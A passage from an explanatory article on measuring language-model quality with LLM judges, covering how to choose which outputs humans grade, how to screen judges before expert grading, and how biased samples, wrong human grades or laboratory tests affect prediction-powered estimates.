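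Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, for samples of 5 to 50 outputs. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human grades for the same accuracy. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, the method had the lower error in 84% of comparisons. In a single trial, which is all an evaluator with one budget gets, it beat random selection only 54% of the time. The advantage also shrank as the samples grew.

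The method assumes that a sample typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues prove that the method beats random selection when the sampling errors in these two kinds of agreement are correlated strongly enough, and they suspect that this condition failed on the datasets where it did worse. The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it measures the judge's correlation with people, not the quality of the generator. Because the chosen outputs aren't a random sample, an evaluator shouldn't put their grades into the prediction-powered formula as if they were.

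### Screening judges before people grade anything

Some faults can be found without any human grades. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues describe a six-stage procedure for choosing both a judge and a model that coaches dental hygiene students. After deciding what to measure, they look for missing or constant scores, compare small local judges with two commercial ones, test whether judges favour related models, and check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. Experts would grade outputs only in the last stage, which they have not yet carried out.

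The screening found that one coaching model's answers were sometimes cut off and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported. Two of the three local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of seven measures. Passing meant only that the test detected no difference between a local judge's agreement with the commercial judges and the two commercial judges' agreement with each other. A real difference would be harder to detect with fewer answers.

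These checks can save experts from spending time on a broken judge, but they don't guarantee its accuracy. As DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, judges can agree because they share a bias. The evaluation is also partly circular because a language model wrote the training examples and reference answers, and no expert checked them.

### Unrepresentative samples and wrong human grades

Every correction requires human grades of outputs like those the judge will score. Grades collected before a developer optimised the generator for the judge's score don't meet this condition, and neither do grades from easier tasks. Even a properly drawn sample can become unrepresentative if graders skip the outputs they find hardest. If they skip 50 of 200, and the judge overrates those 50 more than the rest, the measured difference between the judge's scores and the human grades will be too small, and the confidence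 interval won't account for the error. Grading more of one kind of output is safe if the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and weights the grades accordingly.

Wrong human grades cause errors that a larger sample can't fix. If 60% of outputs are good but the graders also accept a fifth of the bad ones, their pass rate is 68%. Prediction-powered inference will then converge on 68%, and more grades will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Random mistakes can also bias the pass rate. If graders reverse one verdict in ten at random, a true pass rate of 90% appears as 82%, because they reject more good outputs than they accept bad ones. Lee and colleagues assume that graders have resolved their disagreements and that the resulting grades are correct.

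When an experiment can settle the question, its result can replace the human grade in the same formulas. For proposed syntheses, an evaluator could test a random sample of routes in a laboratory and use a reaction predictor on the rest. Precision would still be limited because laboratory work is expensive. With 20 tested routes and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error from the tests alone is about 20 percentage points. Adding the predictor's verdicts would reduce it to about 17 if they correlated with laboratory results as well as they did with the feasibility judgments in Liu and colleagues' study.
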